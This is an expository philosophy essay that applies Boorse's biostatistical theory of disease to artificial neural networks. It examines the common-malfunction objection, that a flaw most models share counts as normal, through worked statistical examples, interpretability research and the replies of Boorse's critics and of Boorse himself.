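# The common-malfunction objection to statistical accounts of normal function in neural networks

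## How a statistical account defines malfunction

On a statistical account, a part of a larger system malfunctions when it does its job much less well than is typical for parts of its kind. Philosophers developed this account to define disease in medicine, where the parts are organs such as hearts and kidneys. It also appears to fit artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers (weights) adjusted by an automatic training process rather than on instructions written by a programmer. The common-malfunction objection is that the account seems to count a defect that nearly everyone has, such as tooth decay, as normal, because having it does not put anyone well below what is typical. Networks trained in similar ways may also share defects.

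The philosopher Christopher Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, gave the best-known version of the rule, which he now calls the biostatistical theory. He started from a circle. Medicine traditionally defines health as the absence of disease, and if one then asks what a disease is, the easy answer is anything inconsistent with health. To get out of the circle he proposed four definitions, which in plain words come to this:

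1. *Reference class.* The population against which to compare an individual is a natural class of organisms that share one functional design. In practice that means one age group of one sex of one species.
2. *Normal function.* A part's normal function is whatever parts of that sort typically contribute, within the reference class, to their owners' survival and reproduction.
3. *Health.* An individual is healthy when each internal part stands ready to do all its normal jobs, on the occasions that usually call for them, at least as efficiently as is typical.
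4. *Disease.* A disease is an internal state that pushes one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency.

(He added a clause on damage from the environment, mainly to cope with diseases that nearly everyone has.)

On these definitions, functions belong to types of part and not to single specimens. The human lens has the function of focusing light on the retina because nearly all human lenses help their owners in that way. A lens clouded by a cataract belongs to the same type, so it still has this function even though it fails to perform it. A lucky accident does not create a function. If one squirrel catches its tail in a crack and so never reaches a car that would have killed it, protection against cars does not become a function of squirrel tails.

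Boorse uses "efficiency" to mean how much a part contributes to the goal of the system it belongs to. A thyroid gland can secrete too much hormone, but it cannot be too efficient, because its function is to secrete the amount the body needs, and an excess does as much damage as a shortage. Malfunction therefore occurs only at the low end of the distribution of efficiency, so a long-distance runner's heart is unusual but not malfunctioning.

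Boorse concedes that people can only set by convention how far below the mean efficiency must fall to count as disease, as with any statistical norm for something that varies continuously. He considers this a minor problem because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* treats the choice of cutoff, together with the choice of reference class, as one of the two issues that have dominated replies to the theory, along with common diseases such as tooth decay.

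Two more features of the theory matter when it is applied outside medicine. First, health requires that parts be ready to perform their functions, so a diabetic who takes insulin every day still has a disease, and so does a haemophiliac who never suffers a cut. Second, the theory defines malfunction by how each part functions, not by overall output. An ordinary man and a strong man with Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands, may be equally unable to lift a heavy weight, but only the second has a malfunction. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield’s Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, still defines pathology as the statistically subnormal functioning of a part, relative to species, sex and age, and holds that a disease in a part is a disease of the whole organism even if it never does noticeable harm.

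### Why the typical, and why no values

Boorse rejects the view, common among writers on medicine, that calling a condition a disease amounts to calling it bad or saying that doctors should treat it. He thinks neither test picks out the right conditions. Being short can be worse for a person than a minor allergy, but only the allergy is a disease. Needing sleep inconveniences everyone, and it isn't a disease either. Cowpox is a disease even when it saves someone's life during a smallpox epidemic. Doctors also perform circumcisions and prescribe contraceptives without thinking that a foreskin or fertility is pathological.

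Boorse also hoped that a clear account of physical disease would help resolve disputes among psychiatrists of the period, such as whether homosexuality was an illness. If disease is a departure from the design of the species, then biologists can discover it, and whether anyone ought to treat it is a separate question that values may settle. He points out that a hen's health is likewise a matter of biology and doesn't depend on the interests of the poultry trade.

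Boorse still has to explain why what is typical should be the standard, since rarity alone doesn't make a trait a malfunction. As he says himself, red hair is rare and harmless. He appeals to species design, the description of an organism found in a physiology textbook. Perhaps no single frog matches the textbook frog, because every frog has oddities and injuries, but a naturalist can arrive at it by averaging over enough frogs. Natural selection keeps such designs constant over any period that matters to medicine, so a doctor treating pancreatitis can rely on the patient having a pancreas near the stomach that secretes the usual enzymes. The abilities in the design spread because they suited the organism's way of life, so what is typical is a good guide to what works. The four definitions themselves, however, mention only what parts contribute now, not their past.

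A statistical account requires only that a part do what is typical for its kind. Haemophilia is a disease because human blood typically clots, but the inability to regrow a severed leg is not, because human legs typically do not grow back. Similarly, seeing less well in the dark than a cat does not make a person night-blind.

### Carrying the definitions over to networks

In *Model Medicine*, Jeong (2026) proposes an anatomy, a physiology and a classification of diseases for AI models. Jeong concedes that nobody has yet defined what is normal for a model, and wants scores that express how many standard deviations a model lies from the mean of its class. This is close to the statistical criterion, but the clause-by-clause translation that follows is an extrapolation from Boorse, who wrote about organisms.

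The individual is a trained model, with one finished set of weights. Its parts come in several sizes. A neuron is a unit that outputs a single number. Language models also contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the position where the model predicts the next one. A circuit is a group of such components that does a job together. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) tests a proposed circuit by removing it, which must damage the model's behaviour on the inputs where the circuit's supposed function applies. The coarsest unit is a learned ability, such as adding two-digit numbers. It is not strictly a part, but it can stand in for one when nobody has located the components responsible.

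This step is easier for organisms than for networks. Rubner (2023) argues in *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions* that a heart that cannot pump still counts as a heart because biologists can identify it by its structure and position rather than by what it does. The heads in one layer of a network start out structurally alike, and which head ends up with which role depends largely on chance, so the fourth head in one network need not correspond to the fourth head in another. Matching heads by what they do instead would exclude any head that fails to do it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that neurons and heads often do not map neatly onto roles, and they doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. The criterion works better for abilities than for single heads.

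There are at least three candidates for the reference class. The narrowest is a set of sibling networks, whose training runs differ only in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides classes of this kind, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes. A second candidate uses checkpoints, the copies of a network that developers save during training. Comparing siblings at the same checkpoint is like Boorse's comparison of people within age groups, which counts an inability to walk as a malfunction in adults but not in babies. The broadest class includes models from several developers, which differ in data, size and architecture, and it is doubtful whether they share anything like one functional design. Boorse's choice of reference classes is disputed even for people. The philosopher Elselijn Kingma objects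 that it lacks an empirical basis, and *On the Limits of Kingma’s Critique of Boorse’s Bio-Statistical Theory* examines this argument.

Survival and reproduction have no obvious counterpart in a neural network, so someone has to choose a task score instead, such as accuracy at predicting the next word or the share of factual questions the model answers correctly. The same head may raise one score and lower another. Boorse faced a mild form of this problem, since he admits that an organism's highest goals depend partly on the biologist's interests. He settled it by looking at what physiology textbooks assume, but developers have no such textbook. Rubner's reply on behalf of biology still applies to networks. The choice of goal depends on the researcher's interests, but whether parts of a given type typically contribute to that goal is a matter of fact. A verdict about a network can therefore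 be value-free relative to a chosen goal, but probably not in any stronger sense.

A score makes it possible to measure efficiency. Xu switches off a group of heads, records how much worse the model does, and compares the damage with that from switching off random groups of the same size. A head's attention pattern is a poor substitute for this test. At one checkpoint, heads that attend to the previous word showed a sharp attention pattern, yet removing them did no detectable damage. In two models, heads of another class already contributed to performance about two billion tokens (word fragments) of training before their characteristic pattern appeared. Boorse prefers function to structure in organisms for his own reasons, mainly that unusual structure can accompany superior as well as inferior performance.

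The requirement of readiness can be applied to neural networks with little difficulty. A network that cannot add has a deficient ability even while its users ask only for poems, provided that models of its class typically have occasion to add.

### One bad seed in fifty

The criterion works best in cases like the following invented one. A developer trains fifty sibling networks and tests how well each one copies strings of random letters from its prompt. The score is the percentage of strings copied without error. Forty-nine of the networks average 94%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, while the remaining network, seed 17, scores 61%.

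Over all fifty networks, the mean is 93.3 and the standard deviation is 4.7. Seed 17 itself accounts for most of that spread, yet it still lies almost seven standard deviations below the mean. It therefore counts as malfunctioning whether the developer sets the cutoff at two, three or five standard deviations below the mean, which is what Boorse meant when he called the exact line academic. A sibling network with a score of 99 would also be unusual, but nothing would be wrong with it.

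The developer can then look for the fault inside the network. Suppose that switching off the heads that do the copying lowers an ordinary sibling's score from 94 to 54, a contribution of 40 points. In seed 17, switching off the nearest equivalent group lowers the score from 61 to 56, a contribution of only 5. This locates the fault in that group of heads. Nobody had to specify beforehand how well a network ought to copy, because the standard comes from its siblings. The choice of class still matters, since 61 might be an ordinary score at an early checkpoint, when all fifty networks are still learning.

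### Components that are for something

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, already describe the parts of a network in terms that suggest functions. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes neurons, layers and circuits as components that take on specialised roles during training, often ones the designers did not foresee. The standard example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that completes a sentence with the right one of two names. *HydraHead* (2026) reports that earlier researchers sorted the circuit's 26 attention heads into seven functional classes. One class is called "backup name movers", which implies a view about what those heads are for.

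Rubner holds that any notion of what a part is supposed to do must allow a particular item to have a function that it cannot perform. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies a similar condition to networks, where a pattern of activity represents something only if it could also misrepresent it. Experimental work has come to the subject of failure independently. *Failure by Interference* (2025) attributes language models' mistakes with balanced parentheses to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether restoring components that a published circuit leaves out will reproduce the model's exact wrong answers.

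An attention head that copies the wrong name could be described as malfunctioning or as having a different role. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects the second description, holding that a component malfunctions when it fails to make its characteristic contribution. The paper bases this standard on what people build and use the system for. On a statistical account, "characteristic" instead means typical of the reference class, so the account depends on most of the class working properly.

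## Why a flaw that most models share counts as normal

Seed 17 stood out only because the other forty-nine copied well. Boorse admitted in 1977 that medicine can't always count on a healthy majority. His problem cases were tooth decay, irritation of the lungs by polluted air, atherosclerosis (the thickening of the arteries with age) and benign enlargement of the prostate in old men. Each is typical of the whole population, or of one sex or age group, yet doctors call it a disease. Earlier in the same paper, he had used tooth decay and atherosclerosis against a cruder theory, which equates health with whatever is statistically normal, but the same examples also raised a problem for his own definitions. He treated the four conditions as an anomaly rather than a refutation, partly because he knew of so few such cases, and he proposed ways around them.

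The prostate case comes from Boorse's choice of reference class. An enlarged prostate is unusual among men of all ages, but Boorse compares old men only with other old men. Comparing sibling networks at the same checkpoint could have the same effect, because the similarities that make siblings a fair comparison may include a flaw.

Critics have drawn two arguments from common diseases. Neander and Millikan argue that when nearly every part of a kind fails, a statistical account implies that the part has no function, and so can't malfunction. Schwartz argues that the part can keep its function while the level of performance that counts as normal falls, and that this happens when far fewer parts fail.

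### No function left to fail at

In *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), the philosopher Karen Neander defends the view that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection kept it. Garson, in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, quotes her objection to Boorse. Disease can spread to most of a population, and if what is typical counts as normal, then once enough people are ill "we cease to be diseased, which is nonsense".

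The human lens illustrates her reasoning. Boorse can call a clouded lens defective only because nearly all other lenses are clear. Now suppose that cataracts cloud nearly every lens in every age group. Lenses then no longer typically focus light, so on Boorse's account focusing light is no longer their function. A clouded lens therefore isn't failing at anything and doesn't count as diseased, even though far more people are blind.

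Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, argues that people class an object as a can opener, a heart or a mating display by what it is for, and that any such class can contain defective members. A can opener that won't open any can is still a can opener. Millikan objects that many writers account for the defective members by saying that typical members do the job, which doesn't explain how the broken ones got into the class. Nor is it always true, since the typical mating display may well attract no mate, and the typical distraction display may fail to distract the predator. These examples are less damaging to Boorse than the cataract epidemic, because he requires only that a trait contribute to survival or reproduction, and a display that works one time in ten still raises the average number of offspring.

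She also has a thought experiment about normal conditions. Philosophers often say that a part has to work only under normal conditions, which might mean the conditions that members of the species are in on average. She imagines that someone tosses every mouse but one, called Amos, into outer space. Normal conditions for mice are now those of outer space, and under them Amos is mainly disposed to explode, even though nothing about him has changed. Boorse's definition of health mentions "typical occasions", so it seems open to a similar complaint. Casini (2017), in *Malfunctions and teleology*, reviews later attempts to repair statistical accounts and rejects them on the related ground that a trait's function depends on how it would behave in the relevant situations, which statistics about its typical behavior don't capture.

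None of these philosophers was writing about neural networks, so applying their views here is an extrapolation. Suppose that none of fifty sibling networks can add. On the statistical criterion, adding is then not a function of that class, and no network in it malfunctions by failing to add. Boorse welcomes the parallel result that people don't malfunction by failing to regrow a leg. But the fifty networks could be unable to add for at least two reasons. The training data may have contained no arithmetic, which resembles the case of the leg. Or a bug may have deleted every plus sign from data that was full of sums, which looks much more like an epidemic. A criterion that uses only the networks' scores must treat the two cases alike, because the scores are the same in both.

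Neander's argument applies only if a function fails more or less completely in nearly everyone. Garson thinks this happens outside science fiction. He cites the harm that ultraviolet radiation does to frogs and toads, and he expects climate change to produce more cases. But most of Boorse's own four conditions don't fit the argument, because they reduce a function without eliminating it. Decayed teeth still chew, thickened arteries still carry blood and irritated lungs still take in air. Boorse can therefore still say what these organs are for, though he can't so easily say that they are doing it badly.

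### The threshold sinks

Schwartz (2007), in *Defining Dysfunction*, concentrates on reduced function. He imagines a 70-year-old, Mr Smith, who had a heart attack some years ago. Afterwards his ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart pushes out with each beat, was about 50%. The average is 60%, but 50% is still in the normal range. His has now dropped to 20%, fluid is collecting in his lungs, and he is short of breath.

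If this puts Smith in the bottom 1% of men his age, more than two standard deviations below the mean, the statistical criterion correctly counts his heart as failing. But suppose that 10% or 20% of 70-year-old men had hearts as weak as his. Schwartz says that Smith's heart would then count as normal, even if all of these men suffered as he does. The larger number of weak hearts changes only how weak a heart must be to count as failing. The function of hearts would still be to pump blood, since most would do it well and the weak ones would do it a little.

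Schwartz calls this the problem of common disease, and he points out that changing the theory of function doesn't remove it. A history of natural selection may establish that hearts are for pumping, but anyone who then uses frequency to decide how much pumping is enough has the same problem as Boorse.

One of his real examples is hip malformation, which is serious in more than 30% of dogs in some breeds. He also cites enlarged prostates, which cause serious urinary trouble in more than 17% of men over 70 (as many as 28% on a looser definition), and senility of the Alzheimer's type, which affects 16% of people over 85.

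Schwartz knows of no disease that everyone has. Stoellger (2023), in *Why It (Also) Matters What Infectious Disease Epidemiologists Call “Disease”*, replies that tooth decay in some form may be one. He also cites the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, which stays in the body for life. In a study of the German population, 55% of participants had signs of past infection, and the estimate for people over 60 in the east of the country was as high as 80%. Most carriers never notice the parasite, so they may not count as having a disease, which makes tooth decay the better example. But Schwartz doesn't need a universal disease, because a condition that affects a large minority is enough for his argument.

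Schwartz also describes the opposite mistake, the problem of healthy populations. If the ejection fractions of 20-year-old men ranged only from 50% to 70%, no doctor would ever diagnose heart failure at that age. Yet if the figures followed a bell curve, the lowest 1% or 2% would still count as malfunctioning. Likewise, if the copying scores of a thousand networks followed a bell curve with a mean of 99 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 23 networks would fall below 98.6, the cutoff two standard deviations below the mean. If the developer improved the training recipe until the mean was 99.8 and the spread was half as wide, about 23 would still fall below the new cutoff. His remedy for both problems is to consider the consequences of poor functioning as well as its frequency.

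In the copying example, the threshold for normal function is two standard deviations below the mean score of the fifty networks. That threshold would shift as more of the networks had seed 17's fault, which cuts its score from about 94 to 61.

| Networks with the fault, out of 50 | Mean score | Standard deviation | Threshold | Does seed 17, at 61, malfunction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.3 | 4.7 | 83.9 | Yes |
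| 5 | 90.7 | 9.9 | 70.8 | Yes |
| 10 | 87.4 | 13.2 | 60.9 | No |
| 25 | 77.5 | 16.5 | 44.5 | No |

Seed 17 has the same weights and makes the same mistakes in every row, but by the third row it narrowly avoids counting as malfunctioning on the statistical account. A developer with one faulty network could get the same result by training a dozen more with the same fault, leaving the original unchanged. Neander's word "nonsense" seems fair here too, even though forty of the fifty networks in the third row work properly and copying is clearly still a function of the class.

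### How common a flaw must be to escape

To find when a statistical account counts a flaw as normal, suppose that a fraction *p* of the models in a reference class have it. The models without the flaw all score *H*, and the flawed ones all score *d* points less.

1. The mean is *H* − *pd*, because a fraction *p* of the models are each *d* points short.
2. The flawed models score *H* − *d*, so they lie (1 − *p*)*d* below the mean.
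3. The standard deviation of scores split in this way is *d*√(*p*(1 − *p*)).
4. Dividing the distance in step 2 by the standard deviation in step 3 gives √((1 − *p*)/*p*).

The flawed models therefore lie √((1 − *p*)/*p*) standard deviations below the mean. If one model in fifty is flawed, this distance is 7, which is why seed 17 was almost seven standard deviations down; slight random variation among the sound networks made the distance a little smaller. The distance falls to 3 if one model in ten is flawed, and to 2 if one in five is. If more than one in five are flawed, the flawed models are inside the normal range.

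The size of the flaw, *d*, does not affect how many standard deviations the flawed models fall below the mean. A worse flaw puts them further below the mean, but it also increases the standard deviation by the same factor. If 30% of models have a flaw, they score about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean whether the flaw lowers their scores by two points or ninety, so a cutoff of two standard deviations will miss them.

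A common cutoff for normal function is two standard deviations. Schwartz reads Boorse as committed to a cutoff near that for any trait that follows a bell curve, and Kraemer's *Statistical Theories of Functions and the Problem of Epidemic Disease* (2013) also defines the normal range as within two standard deviations of the mean. At a cutoff of *k* standard deviations, a flaw counts as normal once the share of models that have it reaches 1/(1 + *k*²), which is 10% for three standard deviations and just under 4% for five. Setting the cutoff at one would raise that share to 50%, but about 16% of the models in a healthy class whose scores follow a bell curve would then count as malfunctioning. A lower cutoff therefore eases the problem of common disease but worsens the problem of healthy populations.

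The criterion has the same problem with real scores, which never fall into two perfectly clean groups. By Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, no more than a fifth of a population can lie two or more standard deviations below its mean, whatever shape the distribution has. Only two clean groups can reach that limit. On a bell curve, only about 2.3% of the population lies that far down.

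How common a malfunction must be before it counts as normal depends on the shape of the distribution. Schwartz's remark that Smith's heart would count as normal if 10% of men had hearts like it assumes something like a bell curve. If those men instead formed a separate group, well apart from everyone else, they would lie three standard deviations below the mean and would still count as ill. People with prostate trouble (17% in his figures) or senility (16%) would also count as ill if they formed distinct groups, at 2.2 and 2.3 standard deviations from the mean. The dogs' hips, at 30%, would count as normal under either distribution. So Schwartz somewhat overstates how rare a condition must be for the criterion to classify it as abnormal, at least where the condition is all or nothing. Some failures in networks may be all or nothing, if a network either forms the circuit for a task or doesn't,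 and others will be matters of degree.

Using the median instead of the mean as the standard helps only while fewer than half the models are flawed. If 40% of the models score 40 and the rest score 90, the median, which is the middle model's score, is 90, and all the flawed models fall far below it. Once more than half the models are flawed, the middle model is a flawed one, and the flawed models' score is the typical score. A developer could reasonably use the ninetieth percentile instead, which would catch flaws that affect up to nine in ten models. But the standard would then be what the best models achieve, while Boorse's theory is about what is typical.

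In a hypothetical class of 100 models, 97 have a flaw and score 40, while three lack it and score 90. The mean is 41.5 and the standard deviation is about 8.5, so the flawed models are only 1.5 points below the mean, or less than a fifth of a standard deviation. None scores below about 24, two standard deviations below the mean, so none counts as malfunctioning. The median and the ninetieth percentile are both 40, so the flawed models meet those standards too.

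The flaw would still count as normal if it were worse. If the 97 models scored 0 instead of 40, the mean would be 2.7 and the standard deviation about 15.3, so the threshold would be roughly −28. No model in such a class could malfunction, because no score could fall below the threshold.

The three working models lie about 5.7 standard deviations above the mean. Boorse's rule counts them as healthy, as it does a long-distance runner's heart. But many anomaly tests are two-sided, so they flag anything unusually far from the mean in either direction. Such a test would flag the three working models, and an engineer who discarded them would be left with only the 97 flawed ones.

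### Causal roles do not avoid the problem

Mechanistic interpretability researchers might think that none of this concerns them, since they usually study one network and rarely rely on what is typical of a class when they say what a component does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes a step in which researchers describe a component's functional role by finding out what causes it to activate, what happens after it activates, or preferably both. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly defines the field by its interest in a system's components, how they are organised and how they interact to produce the behaviour in question.

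*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) adds that researchers must do more than show that a component matters. Removing an attention head may change a model's answers, but that change can fit several accounts of what the head was doing, and later components may partly make up for the loss. The paper compares this with work on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region involved in song disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. To identify a head's role, researchers need experiments for which rival accounts predict different results.

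This is close to the causal-role theory of function, which Robert Cummins proposed in 1975. On this theory, a part's function is what it contributes, together with the other parts, to a capacity of the whole system that an investigator wants to explain. The definition doesn't refer to history or averages, and it applies equally well to one network or many.

Garson argues that the causal-role theory has trouble explaining malfunction. Cummins held that having a function involves having a capacity. On this view, a heart that can no longer pump has lost the function of pumping, and a part can't malfunction if it has no function. Garson finds that causal-role theorists have said little about this problem, and that their answers mostly rely on comparison with other parts of the same type. For Peter Godfrey-Smith, a part malfunctions when it can't do what other parts of its type do that helps explain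 the larger system's capacities. Carl Craver identifies a broken part by comparing it with the typical properties and activities of its type. Both accounts rely on what is typical, so Neander's objection applies to them as it does to Boorse's. If everyone's heart seized up at once, Garson says, no heart would have a function any more, so none would be dysfunctional. Rubner defines a part's function as a typical way in which parts of that type contribute, and he accepts that this may be considered a variant of the statistical view.

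A causal-role theorist who defines capacities more exactly may still need to compare a system with others of its kind. A failing heart may pump well only with drugs and surgery, so whether it has the capacity to pump depends on whether that help is allowed. Likewise, a network may copy a string correctly only when the prompt spells out each step. The theorist still has to say in which conditions the heart or the network ought to work without help. If the answer is "those in which others of its kind do", the account again relies on typicality.

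The other solution Garson considers is to appeal to what people want. Craver hints at this, and Valerie Hardcastle ties what a trait is supposed to do to the aims of the discipline that studies it. Garson replies that he would prefer not to need sleep and would like retractable claws, but his hands are not malfunctioning because they lack claws. To exclude such cases, one has to count only preferences that come with a reasonable expectation, and the only thing that could justify expecting a hand to grip is that hands usually do. This is a good argument about hands, but it is weaker for things that people build, since a developer who trained a network to add has a reason to expect it to do so regardless of how other networks behave.

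Without an outside reason of this kind, the problem can arise before anyone measures a score. Researchers identify classes of attention head, such as backup name movers, by observing what heads do. If every network of a given type failed to develop a useful class of head, researchers working this way would have no name for that class and no reason to count its absence as a fault.

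## Boorse's replies and how they apply to networks

Boorse noticed the problem of common diseases before his critics pressed it, and he has since offered several replies. He compares bodies one location at a time, counts injuries from the environment as diseases however many people have them, and extends the comparison far into the past. Where these replies fail, he is willing to say that a condition isn't a disease and that doctors may treat it anyway. All of these replies concern organisms, so applying them to networks is an extrapolation, and some work much less well there than others.

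### Tooth by tooth

Boorse requires every part of the body to perform its function everywhere such parts usually perform it. He included this requirement to cover small local diseases that barely affect the whole person, such as vitiligo, which removes the pigment from patches of skin. The pigment absorbs ultraviolet light, so a pale patch fails to do something that skin normally does there, however well the rest of the skin is working.

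The same requirement also covers some conditions that nearly everyone has. Boorse describes tooth decay as vitiligo of the teeth. Nearly everyone has a decayed tooth somewhere, but which tooth it is varies from person to person. Most people's upper left canines are sound, so a decayed one is abnormal. Boorse thinks the fatty plaques of atherosclerosis may be abnormal for the same reason.

Suppose everyone has exactly three decayed teeth out of 32, in random positions. About 9% of people then have decay at any given position. If a sound tooth scores 1 and a decayed tooth scores 0, each decayed tooth lies about three standard deviations below the mean for its position. The statistical criterion therefore classifies every decayed tooth as abnormal, even though everyone has tooth decay.

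Suppose that the three decayed teeth are always among the eight large molars. Then 37.5% of people have decay at each of those positions, a decayed molar's distance from the mean shrinks to 1.3 standard deviations, and the molar counts as normal. Boorse's exception for places in the body that typically have decay is wider than it sounds, because with a cutoff of two standard deviations it covers any position where more than one person in five has decay. This could happen in practice, since back teeth do decay more than front teeth.

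Boorse concedes that the reply does not cover conditions that affect an organ evenly, such as irritated lungs and the general thickening of arteries with age. He calls the explanation inadequate, "if not sophistical".

Comparison at every location also implies that almost nobody is entirely healthy. Boorse accepts this in his 2024 paper, where even one dead cell counts as trivial pathology. But he makes an exception for sperm. A healthy man releases roughly 300 million at a time, of which only one or a few can ever fertilize an egg, and a medical handbook he cites counts a sample as normal if less than a quarter of them are dead. If each sperm were a separate part, every male mammal would have a disease, and the defect would belong to the design of mammals, which his theory can't allow. So he treats the whole ejaculate as the part. He has biological reasons (sperm are short-lived and unattached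 to the body), but this means that whether something counts as pathology depends on what one chooses to count as a part.

A test question is the closest equivalent of a tooth for a network, because a developer can put the same question to every model. Suppose 100 models each answer 2,000 factual questions and score 95%. Because their total scores are identical, comparing those scores identifies no malfunction. If the errors are spread evenly, five models miss each question. Those five lie more than four standard deviations below the mean on that question, so every error counts as a malfunction. If all 100 models instead miss the same 100 questions, their total scores are still 95%, but none of the errors counts as a malfunction. The answers are wrong in both cases according to an answer key, and the comparison between models determines only whether a wrong answer is also a malfunction.

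This can happen even if the models don't all make the same errors. Suppose that 200 of the questions are hard and that each model misses its own random half of them. About 50 models then miss each hard question, so no error counts as a malfunction.

More generally, suppose that each model errs on a fraction *e* of the questions, and that the errors are spread evenly over a fraction *q* of them. Each of those questions is then missed by a fraction *e*/*q* of the models, which is below one in five only if *q* is greater than 5*e*. With an error rate of 5%, the errors must be spread over more than a quarter of the questions. With an error rate of 20% or more, at least one in five models will miss some questions, however the errors are distributed. The reply therefore works best for models that make few errors and make them on different questions.

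It has more trouble with the inside of a network, because hidden units (the neurons between the input and the output), like attention heads, don't have matching positions across networks trained from different random seeds. If a developer swaps two units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before. A layer of three units has six equivalent orderings, a layer of ten has 3,628,800, and real layers often have thousands of units. Comparing the second unit of one network with the second unit of another is therefore like comparing one person's canine with a randomly chosen tooth from someone else.

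Researchers therefore have to match the units before they can compare them. One way is to run both networks on the same thousand inputs, record how strongly each unit responds, and pair the units whose responses are most alike. This is reasonable as long as the units work. If a unit detects closing quotation marks in one network but its counterpart in the sibling network produces only noise, the method will pair the working unit with whichever unit in the sibling responds most similarly, which probably won't be the broken one.

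Researchers could instead do what Boorse did with sperm and choose a larger part. The fifth layer of a network does correspond to the fifth layer of its sibling. But a large part can hide much damage. Boorse mentions that a kidney's measured function can stay normal until disease has destroyed about half of its filtering units. A layer with spare capacity could likewise lose many units before its contribution fell noticeably.

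### Injuries from the environment

Boorse added a clause to his definition in 1977 because polluted air irritates everyone's lungs evenly. The new definition counted as a disease either a reduction of some ability below typical efficiency or a limitation on an ability caused by environmental agents, so everyone in a city could have diseased lungs. He reasoned that a description of a species' design should leave out the environment's effects on its members and keep only the defects inherent in the organism. He admitted that the difference between internal and external causes is one of degree, but pointed out that biologists rely on it whenever they say that a trait is under genetic control. The clause also gave him another way to explain why tooth decay is a disease, since bacteria help to cause it.

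Boorse's reply did not cover defects that arise inside the body. He wrote that, on this view, there cannot be a universal genetic disease. He saw that this conflicts with some medical books, which list the ordinary decline of old age among diseases. If the decline comes from inside the body and all old people undergo it, his definitions make it normal. Boorse found this puzzling but not absurd, since much of senility is a return to the limitations of childhood, and no one considers children ill for having them.

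Stoellger reports that Boorse offered to drop the clause in 1997 and had abandoned it by 2014, remarking that it "may not be worth the criticism it evoked". Stoellger thinks the theory needs something like it to account for symptoms that everyone has. He also reports Schwartz's point that the clause wouldn't help with common diseases that have no outside cause. Both seem to be right, so Boorse would need something like the clause and also another way to account for those diseases.

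Citing medical reference works, Boorse still says in his 2024 paper that most people, and perhaps nearly all adults, have coronary atherosclerosis, because fatty streaks appear in most people's arteries by age 20. Without the environmental clause, however, his definitions support that conclusion only if the streaks are in different places in different people, or if the comparison includes people from a time when streaks were rare.

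Whether the clause could help with networks depends on whether training data is an environment that acts on a network or part of the process that forms it.

If the data is an environment, the clause counts far too much as disease. A network trained only on English text can't read Finnish. Because the choice of data caused this limitation, the network would have a disease, as would any network that lacked an ability that other data would have given it. Boorse's idea of subtracting the environment also stops making sense. It makes sense for a lung exposed to polluted air, because the lung would work without the pollution's effects. But removing the effects of training data from a network leaves only its random starting weights, which can't do anything.

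If the data instead helps form the network, as genes help form an animal, then a flaw that comes from the data is inherent. When all the siblings share the flaw, it is like a universal genetic disease, and on Boorse's account there is no such thing. The same goes for a coding error that makes every network of some design ignore the last word of its prompt.

The clause would still apply to damage after training. Suppose a developer compresses fifty finished networks, and a fault in the compression program leaves all of them unable to copy text. An outside agent has damaged networks that already worked, and subtracting its effects leaves fifty sound ones. But this kind of damage is only a small part of what can go wrong with a network.

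A developer can at least find out by experiment whether a flaw comes from the data. In the case where a bug deleted every plus sign from the training text and none of the fifty networks learned to add, the developer could restore the plus signs, train fifty more networks with the same seeds and see whether they can add. If they can, the faulty data was responsible. But if the original text contained no Finnish, adding some would likewise produce networks that can read it. The experiment identifies the cause of an inability, but not whether it is an injury or just a limit. To tell those apart, the developer needs some idea of what the data should have contained, and comparing networks trained on the same data can't provide one.

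Organisms have a milder version of the same problem. *E. coli* bacteria settle in an infant's gut within hours of birth and normally benefit their host, as Stoellger describes, but some strains cause severe illness. Diet is also hard to classify. Human bodies typically make insulin but not vitamin C, so for Boorse a diabetic who takes insulin still has a disease, while someone who gets enough vitamin C doesn't have scurvy. But neither a missing vitamin nor missing data is obviously an "agent".

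The contrast between insulin and vitamin C suggests how to classify a network that adds correctly only with the help of a calculator program. If its siblings typically add unaided, the network is like a diabetic who needs insulin. If none of them can, its need for a calculator is as normal as the human need for vitamin C. But this classification follows from the original definitions, so it doesn't help expose a flaw that all the siblings share.

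Deliberate changes are another odd case. A developer may train a network to lose a dangerous ability, such as explaining how to make a poison. If training is an outside agent, the result is an injury under the clause. Boorse would probably not object, because he says much the same about surgery. In his view, someone who has donated a kidney has a pathological condition, and even a justified operation leaves some pathology, if only a tiny scar, but he doesn't conclude from this that the surgeon was wrong to operate.

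### Comparing with the past

Neander objected that a disease would stop being a disease once enough people caught it. In a 2002 reply quoted by Garson, Boorse said that what is typical of a species must include some of its history. Boorse wanted a period longer than "a lifetime or two" and suggested it might cover "millennia". There is a hint of this as early as 1977, when Boorse described a disease as falling short of a level that the rest of the species has kept up for thousands of years.

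A long baseline deals well with a sudden epidemic. Suppose cataracts begin to cloud every human lens, and the comparison covers everyone born in the last thousand years. If nearly all earlier lenses were clear and the number of births stays constant, clouded lenses will take about 200 years to make up a fifth of the total. Until then, every clouded lens lies more than two standard deviations below the mean clarity, so everyone alive can have the same disease.

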